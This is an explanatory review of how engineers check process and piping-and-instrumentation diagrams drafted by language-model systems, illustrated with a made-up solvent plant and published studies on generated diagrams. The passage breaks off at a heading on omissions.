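# Engineer review of process diagrams generated by language models: what it catches and what it misses

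## Process diagrams and the engineers who check them

A process diagram shows a plant's equipment and the flows that connect it. Engineers use these diagrams to size equipment, order pipe and study hazards long before construction starts on a refinery, chemical works or water treatment plant. Language models can now draft them from a written description. *An Agentic Approach to Automatic Creation of P&ID Diagrams* (Gowaikar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, which produces a first draft for an engineer to verify and adjust. This review is the usual safeguard, and the industry already relies on it for drawings made by people. A competent person reads the draft, corrects it and signs for the result.

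### Three drawings of one small plant

In one part of an imaginary plant, a feed tank holds a liquid solvent at room temperature. A pump raises the liquid to 40 bar, about forty times atmospheric pressure, and pushes it through a heat exchanger, where steam warms it to 150 °C. A control valve after the exchanger sets how fast the liquid enters a reactor. The liquid side of the exchanger can withstand 50 bar. If an operator shuts the valves on both sides of the exchanger while the steam is still on, the trapped liquid expands and the pressure climbs past that limit. A relief valve on the exchanger protects against this by opening at a set pressure and letting liquid out to a safe place.

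A block flow diagram reduces all this to three boxes (storage, preheating, reaction) with arrows between them and perhaps a flow rate, and leaves out the pump. InformIT's textbook chapter *Diagrams for Understanding Chemical Processes* explains that each block stands for a function and may represent several pieces of equipment. Engineers use these sketches to compare candidate processes and drop the weak ones before anyone pays for detailed work, but not to buy equipment.

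The process flow diagram (PFD) shows the tank, pump and exchanger as separate symbols, connected by the main streams with their temperatures, pressures and flow rates. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, also lists the major components of control loops and, where needed for clarity, pump capacities and vessel design pressures. Process engineers use this information to size the pump and exchanger and to write the data sheets that suppliers quote against. The PFD would normally show the control valve but not the relief valve.

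The piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) shows every pipe, valve, instrument and control loop, so it adds much more detail to the example. The pump and exchanger need isolation valves so that a fitter can remove the equipment, and the pump needs a check valve to stop liquid running backwards. The diagram also shows drains at the low points, a flow meter and its controller, the size and material class of each line, and whether the control valve fails open or shut. *Process Plant Safety Information Repository and Support for Safety Applications*, by Chung, de Brugha and colleagues, lists some of the design rules that apply at this level. One forbids an isolation valve between a pressure vessel and its relief valve, because somebody could close it and leave the vessel unprotected.

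Each of these items carries a tag, a unique number that identifies it across all project documents. In the example, the tank is TK-101, the pump P-101, the exchanger E-101, the control valve FV-101 and the relief valve PSV-101. The tag connects the symbol to a row in the equipment list, a data sheet, a purchase order and eventually a metal plate on the item. This is why *P&ID Part 4* (2010), part of a series from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), treats a set of P&IDs as a kind of database.

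Most of the spending and most of the danger come from work that follows the P&ID. Training slides from AIChE list its uses as equipment and piping design, estimating, purchasing, tracking construction and training operators. The team that studies the plant's hazards also works from it. The US rule on highly hazardous chemicals, published by eCFR, requires employers to hold the P&IDs and the design basis of the relief system, along with a block flow diagram or simplified PFD. Unlike a block flow diagram, a P&ID shows valves, and a wrong one can end up in the plant.

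The textbook chapter on InformIT describes a representative medium-sized company whose new plant needs 120 P&IDs. An outside engineering firm spends two to six months on them, and both companies review every sheet. Large projects have several hundred, according to Digital Refining's *Piping and Instrument Diagrams Part 2*, and every other discipline plans its staffing around their due date. The rest of the project is therefore usually waiting on the people who check P&IDs.

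### The ordinary checking chain

Companies name the steps differently, but the sequence is fairly stable. Red-Bag, an online library of engineering procedures, publishes a detailed version from a contractor with an office in The Hague. In it, the engineer who produced the document, called the originator, checks it first and initials a box marked "BY". The lead engineer or a delegate then checks it and initials another box. The originator may never do this second check.

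Other disciplines also comment, either by each marking up their own print or by passing one print from desk to desk with a routing slip. For P&IDs, a companion procedure on Red-Bag adds a meeting where process, control and equipment engineers go through the drawings in detail and mark the agreed comments on a single copy. A drafter enters the changes, and then the drafter and the engineer, in that order, check the new print against the marked one. This step is called back-checking. They send the print round again until it is acceptable. The client has a similar round of comments and meeting.

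The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes next. A team works through the P&ID and asks what happens if each condition deviates. Its timing varies. A project schedule from Editions Technip puts it between issuing the P&IDs for design and issuing them for construction, while Digital Refining lists it before approval for design. In the first arrangement, piping designers may already be working from a drawing that the HAZOP will change.

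Approval is the responsible engineer's recorded acceptance of the design. In the Red-Bag procedure, the project manager verifies that the document includes the known project requirements and recent changes, that somebody has dealt with the client's comments, that the signatures are there and that the presentation is neat. Most of these checks confirm that earlier steps happened, so the document is unlikely to get a new technical review at this point that could catch errors the checker and the review meeting missed. The manager then certifies the document as "Released for Construction", and contractors build from it.

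Some companies separate the roles less strictly. AVEVA's *Schematic Model Manager User Guide*, for a program that manages P&IDs, gives an example in which the process engineering lead both prepares and checks the "Issued for Approval" revision, and the project manager and client approve it. The number of signatures on a drawing therefore doesn't reliably show how many people have independently worked through it.

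### What a checker does with a drawing

Much of the work is tracing lines. The checker starts at TK-101 and follows the line to the reactor, checking that each symbol belongs there and faces the right way, and that the line size still makes sense. If the line runs off the sheet, the checker finds the sheet where it continues. Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026) report in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* that engineers still do this by hand in PDF or design-software files. They call this manual process slow and error-prone, and report that most industrial P&IDs exist only as PDFs or on paper.

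Tracing shows whether a drawing is internally consistent, but not whether P-101 on the drawing is the same pump as P-101 on the data sheet, so the checker also compares documents. Red-Bag's *Consistency Check Form* lists ten such comparisons on one page. The checker compares the PFD with the basis of design, which is the agreed statement of what the plant has to do. The checker also compares the equipment list with the data sheets, and the line table (a list of every pipe with its size, pressure and temperature) with the P&IDs and several other documents. Each row of the form has spaces for the checker and the lead process engineer to sign.

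Two documents can agree even though both are wrong or both leave something out. For this reason, Ford, Bacon & Davis, an engineering contractor, told an AIChE audience in 2019 to treat accuracy, completeness and consistency as separate jobs. Completeness is harder to check because the checker has to think of things that are not on the page. Someone could trace every line in the example without being prompted to ask what happens when the steam fails. Checklists help by supplying such prompts. The safety checklist in a guide on Red-Bag covers dangerous conditions during start-up and shutdown, failures of utilities such as steam or cooling water, and heavy oil that cools and plugs a dead-end pipe.

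The checker records all this on the drawing by hand, usually in colour. Chemical Processing's *Make Your Drawings Match Your Process* gives the convention as red for new items, green for deletions, blue for comments, and yellow for drafters to show what they have done. The contractor's procedure on Red-Bag also has a colour for ticking off correct data, which helps because an unmarked area could be one the checker approved or one the checker never reached. Often one person marks up the drawing and another changes the master file, so corrections can be lost in the transfer. PIP's *Document Mark-up Guidelines* (2020) give industry guidance for this arrangement.

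Some of this labour comes from the way companies store drawings. Seqwater's *Piping and Instrumentation Diagram Drafting Procedure* (2025), from an Australian water utility, has drafters put main process lines on one AutoCAD layer and valves on another, each with its own line thickness. The layer identifies a line as a main pipe but does not record which pump the pipe comes from. DEXPI, an open data format for process diagrams, stores the plant as objects and connections. Gowaikar and colleagues describe three parts to a DEXPI file: a conceptual model with the equipment, its attributes and its connections; a drawing part with the page and border; and a catalogue of symbol shapes. In such a file, P-101 is a pump with a stated connection to E-101, however the sheet is laid out. A program can follow that connection without interpreting a picture and can read the set pressure of PSV-101 as a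 number, but it cannot determine from the file alone whether the engineer meant a different number.

### Measuring a check

The detection rate of a check is the number of errors found divided by the number present. On a live project, nobody knows how many errors are present. Some never surface, so a rate based only on the errors found during the check and those that surface later will be too high. Researchers therefore put known mistakes, called planted errors, into a document and count how many a checker finds. A false alarm is a correct item that the checker marks as wrong. An omission is an error in which something is missing, such as a relief valve.

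Suppose an experimenter plants 20 errors in a set of P&IDs. Twelve are visible mistakes, such as a wrong set pressure or a check valve drawn backwards, and eight are omissions. A checker makes 18 marks, of which 14 hit planted errors. (The figures are invented.)

| Kind of planted error | Present | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item on the drawing | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Omission | 8 | 3 | 38% |
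| All | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The other four marks, 22% of the total, are false alarms. Someone has to investigate each one, and if a checker raises too many, colleagues will pay less attention to the checker's other marks. The overall detection rate of 70% describes neither row of the table well. A different mix of errors would change it substantially even if the checker's skill stayed the same, so a detection rate means little without a description of the planted errors. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to see than natural ones. The original drawing may have had faults too, so an apparent false alarm could be a real error.

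### Why a finished-looking drawing can be wrong

An engineer reviewing a process diagram drafted by a language model may remove some errors and miss others, so a company needs to know how far it can rely on the reviewer's signature. Review is difficult partly because a program that converts the model's output into standard symbols produces equally clean linework whether or not the engineering is sound. O'Reilly's *Checklists for Engineering Flow Diagrams* describes placing the equipment, piping and identifications as only the initial phase of completing a diagram, with many details still to add before the process works safely and economically. A person's early draft usually looks unfinished. In the Red-Bag procedure for P&IDs, the engineer begins with a hand-drawn outline of equipment and major lines, and later issues are marked "HOLD" wherever information is missing.

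Some errors do not show in a diagram's symbols. In Chung and colleagues' demonstration of checking software, a relief valve was set at 55 bar on equipment limited to 50 bar. The valve's symbol looks the same at either pressure, so a reader can catch the mistake only by comparing the two numbers.

Omissions can be even harder to catch. Suppose a draft of the running example has everything described so far, with PSV-101 correctly set at 50 bar and every tag in order. The steam side of the exchanger, E-101, might withstand only 12 bar. If a tube bursts, liquid at 40 bar pours into the steam side, which may need its own relief valve, and the draft doesn't have one. A checker who traces the lines will find no break in them. Comparing tags with the equipment and instrument lists won't reveal the missing valve either if someone compiled those lists from the same drawing.

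## How a language model drafts a diagram and where the engineer comes in

The draft with no relief valve on the steam side of E-101 would begin as a few sentences of text saying that a pump sends solvent through a heat exchanger to a reactor. A language model turns this text into equipment, lines and tags. Most systems do this in stages, and each stage produces something an engineer could read, such as a list, a data file or a drawing. Some mistakes are easy to see in one of these and nearly invisible in another, so the stage at which the engineer reviews the work affects which mistakes they are likely to catch.

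### The P&ID copilot, stage by stage

The ACPID copilot, built by Gowaikar and colleagues, dates from December 2024, which is early for this field, but its stages are easy to tell apart. The model writes text, and conventional programs turn the text into a drawing. The group decided against having a model draw the diagram directly because P&IDs are too intricate for image generation.

In the first stage, planning, a language model (GPT-4-Turbo in the tests) breaks the user's description into steps that each add an element or a connection. An element can be a piece of equipment, an instrument or an actuating system (the parts that move a valve). For the running example, the plan might be to add tank TK-101, add pump P-101, connect the two, add exchanger E-101, and so on.

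In the execution stage, a model carries out the steps one at a time. Each prompt contains the step, the part of the user's description it came from, and the outputs of all earlier steps. An instruction to connect the pump to the exchanger therefore refers to items that already exist. But a wrong item from an early step also becomes part of the context for every later step.

A rule-based program then validates the result by checking the flow of the steps and the transitions between them, and it removes steps that are not connected to the rest. These are its only checks, and Gowaikar and colleagues leave rules about the content of the P&ID to future work. The program would therefore accept an isolation valve between E-101 and PSV-101, which ordinary design rules forbid.

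This stage outputs structured text in a small language that the group designed. The text is an intermediate representation, a simple list of equipment and connections that a program later converts to DEXPI, a standard format. DEXPI files use XML, a markup format, and have strict rules about which fields go where, so the simpler language gives the model less syntax to get wrong. The group expects this to improve the translation, which is plausible, but they did not test this stage separately.

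Fixed rules then translate the list into DEXPI. The same entry always produces the same output, so any fault in the translator is repeatable and needs fixing only once. However, the translation also carries over any mistakes in the list. If the list connects the steam line to the wrong nozzle, the DEXPI file will be well-formed XML with the same wrong connection.

At this point the file holds equipment and connections but no layout. Another program draws them in Microsoft Visio. The engineer then verifies the elements and connections, and adjusts the drawing to suit the project, earlier design standards or personal preference. Afterward, the copilot copies the positions and shapes back into the DEXPI file.

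The engineer completes this sequence for one subsystem, then repeats it for the next. The copilot also writes a plain-language description of the P&ID so far, which can go into the next prompt. Small pieces should be easier to check than a full sheet, but some hazards only appear when two pieces are connected. For example, the steam supply to E-101 and the solvent line might be drafted in different rounds, and a burst tube involves both.

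### What the copilot's scores measure

The group compared the copilot with GPT-4-Turbo alone. The zero-shot prompt contained only the request, and the few-shot prompt added samples of real DEXPI output. The test material came from examples published by the consortium that maintains DEXPI.

| Method | Soundness (about 132 items) | Completeness (555 sections) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.33% | 0% |
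| Few-shot | 65.90% | 68.28% |
| Copilot | 96.96% | 92.97% |

To measure completeness, the group checked whether each section had the right type of XML entry and the fields that other software needs, such as an ID, nozzles and a position. The copilot's score means that about 39 of the 555 sections failed. Few-shot prompting did about as well as the copilot on simple equipment and attributes but worse on connections, instruments and actuating systems. The copilot's advantage matters because those items are much of what distinguishes a P&ID from a PFD.

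Soundness is the share of elements, connections and attributes named in the prompt that appear in the output in some structured form, so "97% sound" does not mean "97% correct". The group counted an item even if the surrounding XML was wrong, because GPT-4-Turbo alone rarely produced credible XML. The copilot omitted about four of the 132 items by this measure, and the zero-shot model omitted about 55.

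The score does not depend on whether the plant would work. If the prompt never mentions a relief valve on the steam side, a draft without one can still score 100%. An unrequested valve would not lower the score either. If the user types the wrong set pressure for PSV-101 and the copilot reproduces it, that counts as a success.

So soundness measures how faithfully the copilot draws what the prompt specifies. This matters because a reviewer who has to find forty dropped items will have less attention left for the engineering. But the more dangerous omissions are likely to be items left out of the prompt itself. If the engineer who wrote the prompt also checks the drawing, they may overlook the same items again.

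Gowaikar and colleagues proposed the engineer's review but did not measure it. In their experiments they scored only the DEXPI files, so they did not report how many errors an engineer found or missed in the Visio drawings, or how long a review took. Their statement that the copilot saves time overall is an estimate. They also acknowledge that the test set was small, because companies keep real P&IDs private, and that users must word their prompts carefully for the sequence to run to the end.

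The model is also old. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) reports that agents (language models that can use tools and act on the results) running Claude Opus 5.5 drafted 14 P&ID sheets in DEXPI for an ammonia plant in October 2026, with no errors under the platform's own checks. Those agents could run a validator and fix what it reported, so the comparison with the zero-shot test is not fair. Still, the 0% in the table is best read as a result for older models. The other weakness remains with newer models, because a file can be valid even when the plant it describes is badly designed.

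### Relying on a simulator

A process simulator calculates the flows, temperatures and pressures in a plant from physical laws. If a proposed plant creates mass from nothing, the simulator can reveal the error even if no engineer notices it. Sakhinana, Gupta and Runkana (2025) built the system in *AutoChemSchematic AI* around this kind of test and say it works with "minimal human intervention". They trained two small language models on about 20,000 questions and answers written by larger models, gave the small models access to a database of production processes for 1,020 chemicals, and tested feasibility in DWSIM, an open-source simulator.

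The models produced paragraphs of text, which a person read and used to assemble the flowsheets in DWSIM by hand. DWSIM has no dedicated tools for drawing P&IDs, so the two examples, for nitric acid and sulfuric acid, came from a separate online drawing program. That person had to decide what equipment the text meant and how to connect it. This is a kind of review, but Sakhinana and colleagues do not report what the person filled in or corrected. A successful simulation therefore partly reflects that person's decisions.

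The generated text probably needed correcting. In the nitric acid description, the air is at 1–2 atmospheres after compression and then enters a reactor at 9 atmospheres, with no step to raise the pressure. The text for the sulfuric acid P&ID includes the sentence "Safety instrumentation is vital", then goes straight to the conclusion, and it names no relief valve. An engineer reading either text would likely question it. Someone has to resolve the pressure gap before the simulation can represent the process properly. The missing relief valve is a worse problem because mass and energy balances close without one.

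Most of the group's scores come from outside the simulator. A reward model, trained to grade answers, rated the texts from 0 to 4 on qualities such as correctness and coherence. Other scores measured how closely the wording matched reference answers. For the 100 chemicals held back for testing, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku had written those references. The design allows a human judge instead of a model in the feedback loop, which would have an engineer read the text before anyone builds on it.

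*From Text to Simulation* (Tian, Du and colleagues, 2026) automates the part that Sakhinana and colleagues did by hand. One agent interprets the task, another lays out the equipment and connections, a third sets the operating parameters and a fourth evaluates the result. A simulation converges when the program finds numbers that satisfy its equations. The paper reports a 31.1% improvement over the best earlier methods in the rate at which simulations converge, and 89.0% less design time than experts working manually. Neither figure measures how many of the converged designs an engineer would accept.

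Chemasim, the in-house simulator at the chemical company BASF, runs from text files. *Context is all you need* (2026) describes two agents that use it, one that develops the process and one that writes and runs the input files. An engineer can edit the same files, and so could step in at almost any point without special software. The agents handled three case studies on reaction and distillation, but had trouble interpreting complex thermodynamic behaviour beyond the usual cases in the literature. The developers see the system's future role as supporting decisions that engineers make.

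### Starting from a drawing

*Sketch2Simulation* (Bahamdan, Hedengren and colleagues, 2026) works in the other direction, turning an existing process diagram into a model in Aspen HYSYS, a commercial simulator. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, describes the diagram from left to right, then writes a structured list in two passes. The first pass records every piece of equipment. The second records every stream and may connect it only to equipment from the first pass, which makes it harder for the language model to invent a vessel halfway through.

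Fixed rules adapt the list to the simulator. For example, they insert a mixer where several lines run straight into a pump, because a pump in HYSYS should have a single inlet. Other language models then write code that builds the plant in HYSYS. If the code crashes, a model reads the error log and tries to repair it. Near the start, a second model call compares the description with the drawing and gives a confidence signal, but it doesn't correct anything. No engineer is involved between the drawing and the finished HYSYS model.

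The group tried four published diagrams with 4 to 14 pieces of equipment. They scored each model with F1, which has a maximum of 1.00 and falls when the system misses real items or adds false ones. The two simpler diagrams scored 1.00 throughout. A crude oil distillation unit scored 0.93 on connections, which the group attributes to limits in how outside programs can control HYSYS. The largest, an aromatics plant with 24 streams, scored 0.96 on streams and 0.98 on connections.

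All four models ran, including the aromatics plant model despite its errors, so a successful run is not enough to show that a model is correct. The aromatics model left out the fuel gas header and a recycle stream between the feed pump and the storage drum. It also took the quench stream from the feed heater, while the drawing showed it coming from the recycle gas compressor. A quench cools the reactor, so supplying it from a heater defeats the purpose. Bahamdan and colleagues call these deviations minor, which is fair as a description of the score, but they are serious for a plant.

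An engineer who checked the list against the drawing could probably have found all three, since there are only 24 streams. Starting from a drawing has the advantage of providing an original to compare against, but the comparison would only test whether the drawing was copied correctly.

Another diagram, of a process that removes sulfur compounds from jet fuel, lacked a line between a washing vessel and the reactor. The system correctly added the connection. But when the group ran the description stage five times with randomness switched off, the model sometimes interpreted this ambiguous spot differently. A reviewer would want to know which lines came from the drawing and which were guesses, but the list doesn't show this. It sorts streams into feeds, intermediates and products.

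### Accepting one revision at a time

Schweidtmann says that most agents for engineering tasks work with little human oversight, and proposes a more demanding role for the engineer. ChemE-as-Code is an open-source platform that represents the whole plant as linked files in Git, a system that programmers use to record every change to their code. An agent edits the files, programs check them, and the agent fixes the errors it can. A person then accepts or rejects the revision.

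The reviewer reads a diff (a list of changes since the last accepted version), the check results and the calculations behind the new values. The platform writes DEXPI files in a consistent form, so a small change to a sheet with tens of thousands of lines still gives a short diff. It also records whether each entered or calculated value was given (with the source), assumed (with the reason) or calculated (with the name of the tool), which would let a reviewer look at the assumptions first.

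Schweidtmann classifies revisions as proposed, checked or approved. A revision is proposed when an agent or a person has drafted it, and checked once the programs report no serious errors, with any remaining warnings listed beside it. Only a responsible engineer can approve it. These distinctions guard against the common mistake of assuming that someone has looked at a revision because it passed the checks.

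So far, human review is mostly a policy, because the platform does not require the reviewer to be a person, although a setting on the server that hosts the files could require sign-off before a change takes effect. In the ammonia case, other agents running the same model accepted the changes, and no independent engineer has reviewed the design. Schweidtmann did step in eight times during about 27 hours of agent work, counting the original brief. In some of these cases, the agents had stopped to ask him for a decision, such as whether to allow two exceptions to the layout rules. This is a useful way to bring in an engineer, but it only works for problems the agent detects.

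### What each position lets the engineer see

| System | Starts from | Where a person enters | What the person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowaikar and colleagues | Written description | After each subsystem's drawing | A picture in Visio |
| Sakhinana and colleagues | Written request | Between text and simulator | Paragraphs of text |
| Bahamdan and colleagues | Existing diagram | No planned point; the list would be the natural one | A structured list of equipment and streams |
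| Schweidtmann | Written brief | Before each revision takes effect | A list of changes with check results |

None of the four measured how many errors an engineer catches at these points, so any ranking of the points is guesswork. Bahamdan and colleagues summarise limited evidence on timing from a study by Liang, Groll and Sin, who connected an agent to AVEVA's process simulator. Building a model step by step with the user was more reliable than asking for everything in one prompt. The single prompt was faster, but the results still needed expert oversight because of oversimplification and calculation errors. This favours involving the engineer early and often, although it is slower.

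A change to the running example shows why the form matters. Suppose an agent replaces P-101 with a pump that delivers 55 bar instead of 40. The liquid side of E-101 can still withstand only 50 bar, and PSV-101 still opens at 50.

The picture barely changes, because the pump symbol is the same at either pressure. Pictures are better for checking arrangement and spotting missing parts. An engineer who is used to seeing a relief valve on both sides of an exchanger may notice that the steam side has none, even without looking for it.

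The structured list contains all three pressures, probably in separate rows. A patient reader can find the conflict between them, and a program can find it faster if someone has written the rule. The missing steam-side valve is harder to spot in the list than in the picture because the list has no row for it and no gap where it should be.

The diff shows the reviewer the new pump pressure, perhaps with the agent's reason for it, which is a good prompt to ask what else the change affects. But the limit on E-101 has not changed, so it does not appear in the diff, and the reviewer has to know to look it up. A diff is also little help with a first draft, where everything is new. If the reviewer accepts that draft without the steam-side valve, later diffs will not show the omission unless somebody adds the valve.

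## What goes wrong in generated diagrams

The missing relief valve on the steam side of E-101 is a made-up example. Real examples are harder to find because most developers publish only scores, and a score of 97% doesn't show what is wrong with the other 3%. Zhu, Tong and Ren (2026), in *Separating Engineering Reasoning from DEXPI Serialization in LLM-Based Greenfield Surface-Process Design*, kept every file their model produced, repaired none, and published a list of what an engineering review found wrong with each.

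### Six designs for gas storage

Two of the three authors work for an engineering company in the Chinese oil group Sinopec, and their cases come from underground gas storage. Operators of these sites compress pipeline gas into wells and later withdraw it for export. The study had three design briefs:

- **Case 1, injection.** Gas arrives at 80–100 bar and about 2 °C. The plant must deliver 700,000 standard cubic metres a day to the wells at up to 350 bar and no more than 60 °C.
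- **Case 2, withdrawal.** Gas leaves the wells at 120–140 bar and about 25 °C. The plant must export 450,000 standard cubic metres a day at 65–75 bar and no more than 45 °C.
- **Case 3, injection at two pressures.** Of 900,000 standard cubic metres a day, 300,000 go to one group of wells at 200 bar and 600,000 to another at 300 bar, both at no more than 55 °C.

A standard cubic metre is the amount of gas that fills one cubic metre at a fixed reference temperature and pressure, close to everyday conditions. The model chose the equipment, its order, and all the intermediate temperatures and pressures.

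The model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with its reasoning mode off. It answered each brief twice, once with each of two methods. In the direct method, it wrote a complete DEXPI file. The prompt for this included the official DEXPI reference files, which brought it to about 122,000 tokens (short pieces of text). In the other method, it wrote an intermediate representation, a short list of equipment and streams with a flow, pressure and temperature for each stream. That prompt took fewer than 700 tokens. All six outputs describe the plant at PFD level.

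A program then checked the format, using the official schema for DEXPI (a file that defines which elements may appear where) and a minimal check of structure for the short list. The engineering review then checked whether the streams connect, whether the flows are there, whether each change in temperature or pressure suits the equipment named, and whether the gas leaves in the state the brief requires. The last column of the table combines the two results.

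| Case | Output | Format check | Engineering review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DEXPI file | Pass | Reject | Fail |
| 1 | Short list | Pass | Warn | Warn |
| 2 | DEXPI file | Pass | Warn | Warn |
| 2 | Short list | Pass | Reject | Fail |
| 3 | DEXPI file | Fail | Warn | Fail |
| 3 | Short list | Pass | Accept | Pass |

Both designs rejected in review had passed the format check, and the only file that failed it had a broadly sound arrangement. Each method produced one rejected design, so the table is not evidence that the short list leads to better engineering.

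### The cooler that heats

In the short list for Case 2, a control valve takes the gas from 128 bar and 25 °C to 70 bar and 12 °C. The next item is called "Export Gas Cooler", but the gas leaves it warmer, at 69 bar and 35 °C.

To catch this, a reader has to compare the equipment's name with the temperatures of the streams entering and leaving it. None of the three looks wrong by itself. The outlet temperature of 35 °C is below the export limit of 45 °C, so a reviewer who compared only the final stream with the requirements would pass the design. The same check would pass the DEXPI file for Case 1, where an aftercooler heats the gas from 48 to 55 °C and the limit is 60 °C.

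The three facts are close together in the short list, which has five streams and took the model 434 tokens to write, compared with 6,655 for the DEXPI file for the same brief. Zhu and colleagues consider ease of inspection the short list's clearest advantage. The difference in length supports this view, although they did not time anyone reading either version.

A format check can't find the fault because it looks at each field separately. It checks that the name is text and the temperature is a number, so it accepts 35 as well as 5. A program could find the fault with a rule that gas must leave a cooler colder than it entered, but somebody has to write that rule, and the program has to recognise the item as a cooler. Recognising it is easier if the file records the equipment type in its own field than if the only clue is a word in the name.

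A reviewer who finds the contradiction still has to decide how to fix it. Changing 35 °C to 10 °C or renaming the cooler a heater would remove it. But the gas arrives at 25 °C and may leave at anything up to 45 °C, so the temperature limit requires neither a cooler nor a heater. Correcting only the number would make the drawing consistent but leave in an unnecessary cooler. An engineer might still want a heater before the valve, because wet gas that gets cold enough can form ice-like solids that block the pipe.

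The DEXPI file for Case 2 arguably has the worse version of this mistake. The valve raises the gas from about 25 to 48 °C, and the cooler then brings it down to 35 °C. Natural gas normally gets colder when it expands through a valve at these pressures. The review gave only a warning, on the grounds that nobody could calculate the temperature without the composition of the gas. Many process engineers would probably have been harsher. The wrong value also makes the unnecessary cooler look essential, because gas at 48 °C would be over the export limit.

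### The other defects

In the DEXPI file for Case 1, the stream that should bring gas from the supply to the inlet meter has the meter's inlet port as both its source and its target, so the supply isn't connected to the plant. The file is still valid because the port exists. A reader who follows the gas from the supply will find the break at once, but one who starts at the first compressor may not.

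Most of the main streams in that file, and both branches to the wells, have no flow value. The design also has a third compressor that doesn't clearly raise the pressure, which matters because compressors are among the most expensive machines in such a plant.

The DEXPI file for Case 2 contains an "Export Flow Meter", tagged FT-01, with no ports for gas and no connection to any stream. Someone checking equipment against a list would miss the error because the meter is there, but someone tracing the gas from the wells to the pipeline would see that it never passes through a flow meter.

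Case 3 failed the format check because it had a data element where the schema doesn't allow one. Its flows add up (300,000 + 600,000 = 900,000), but the file doesn't state that they are in standard cubic metres. At 200 bar the same gas takes up roughly 1/200 of the space, so anyone who read the figures as actual volumes would make the pipes far too large.

The short list for Case 1 has the gas at 350 bar, then 348, then 350 again, with nothing in between that could raise the pressure. Strictly, this is as impossible as the cooler. The reviewer gave it only a warning, presumably because 2 bar in 350 could be careless rounding. Another reviewer could have set a different threshold for rejection.

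These six outputs show that such faults occur, but not how often. Each method was run only once per brief, and a second run might have produced different faults. Zhu and colleagues did not simulate any of the designs or calculate fluid properties, so "accept" means only that no contradiction was found on reading the design. The review took place after the outputs were generated and was not blind, since a DEXPI file is easy to tell from a short list. The paper does not report how many people took part or whether they would have agreed, and it gives no estimate of what they missed. The two methods differ in prompt length, instructions and validator as well as format, so any difference between their results can't be attributed to format alone. Unlike Schweidtmann's agents, the model had no tools and no chance to correct itself.

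### Sorting errors by what it takes to see them

Sorting errors by what a reviewer needs to notice them helps in planning a review. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorts errors in chip-design code in a similar way. Its three classes are errors found when a program parses the code, when a program checks it against fixed constraints, and when a simulation compares the chip with its specification. Process diagrams need more classes because much of the evidence that a P&ID is wrong is in other documents or in what an engineer knows. The examples below use the solvent plant.

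| Error | What the reviewer needs | Example on the P&ID |
|---|---|---|
| File format | A program that parses the file | A misspelt closing tag in the XML |
| Connection or direction | To trace the line and know what each end is for | The check valve after P-101 faces the pump |
| Contradiction within the drawing | Two facts from the same sheet | PSV-101 opens at 55 bar, but the label on E-101 gives a limit of 50 |
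| Contradiction with another document | Both documents, in matching revisions | A line is 80 mm on the P&ID and 100 mm in the line list |
| Omission | An expectation of what should be there | No relief valve on the steam side of E-101 |
| Plausible wrong value | A calculation, or the source of the number | A 50 mm line where the flow needs 80 mm |
| Consistent but unsuitable design | Knowledge of the process and its purpose | FV-101 fails open, but the reactor needs its feed to stop |

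The same mistake can fall into different classes at different companies. A reviewer can see that PSV-101 has the wrong setting from a single sheet if the company prints design pressures on its P&IDs, but has to open a second document if they appear only on data sheets.

### Format and connection errors

Format errors take a reviewer the least time, since the file usually won't load. They can still be common when a model has to produce everything at once. Laub, Bosetti and Bardow (2026) found in *Text-to-flowsheet* that a single prompt gave no usable structured flowsheet for 22 of 30 process descriptions, which is one reason they built their flowsheets step by step. In simpler notations, format errors are a small share of the failures. *OODEval* (2026) tested 29 models on software design diagrams and classed about 7% of the failures as syntax errors and 86% as errors of meaning. In *NOMAD*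 (2025), also on software diagrams, every generated diagram had correct syntax, and the errors were missing, spurious or wrong items.

Checking syntax also takes much less time than reviewing content. *Spec2Control* (2025) covers generated diagrams of control logic, which define how a plant's controllers respond to its instruments. It estimates that checking syntax takes about 5 minutes per diagram, while reviewing content takes a median of 43 minutes per plant section and nearly two hours for the longest. These estimates are based on an average time per element, not on timings of engineers at work.

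Connection errors are more troublesome because the file loads and every part is present. In *SchGen*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in circuit diagrams, which, like P&IDs, consist of symbols joined by lines. They trained the same model to write diagrams in different ways, and six experts judged the results. One version drew each wire by its coordinates on the page, while another named the two pins to connect and also used simpler placement instructions.

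| How the model specified a wire | Passed automatic checks | Judged functional by experts | Connection errors per diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coordinates | 97.6% | 12.0% | 4.92 |
| By naming the pins | 96.0% | 82.6% | 0.24 |

The automatic checks covered short circuits and illegal connections, yet their pass rate was almost the same for the two versions. Wrong or missing components were rare in both, at 0.18 and 0.02 per diagram, so nearly all the errors in the weaker version were in the wiring. These figures won't apply to chemical plants, but they are a good reason not to infer much from a high pass rate.

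Some connections are wrong only because of what flows through them. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026) gives the example of a fluid interface joined to an electrical port in SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems. The researchers made 1,402 faulty models of this general kind and kept only those that the compiler accepted, so the remaining models were valid files that described something impossible.

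In a subtler version of this error, a generated flowsheet swaps the two outlets of a distillation column. A column separates a mixture by boiling point, and the component that boils more easily leaves at the top. The swapped flowsheet looks normal, and a reader who didn't know the chemicals would not find the error by tracing the lines. Laub and colleagues have a program calculate the boiling points and switch the outlets if they are the wrong way round.

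Crowded areas of a diagram are worth reading more slowly. When Bahamdan and colleagues converted a drawing of an aromatics plant, the two missing items and the misplaced quench stream were all in densely connected recycle sections, where streams overlap on the page.

### Contradictions between documents

Schweidtmann reports a contradiction in the ammonia plant that his agents designed. The data sheet for the reformer furnace, H-101, gives its heat duty as 68,616 kW. The flowsheet gives 69,829 kW because an agent revised it later. The gap is under 2% and may not matter for this furnace, but a reviewer who reads only one of the documents has no reason to doubt its figure. The platform has rules that check whether the tag H-101 refers to the same item everywhere, but none that compare the two duties.

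Errors like this tend to appear after the first draft, when somebody changes one document and not the others. A reviewer needs to know that the documents being compared belong to the same revision. Otherwise, a difference between them could be a mistake or could just mean that one copy is old.

### Omissions

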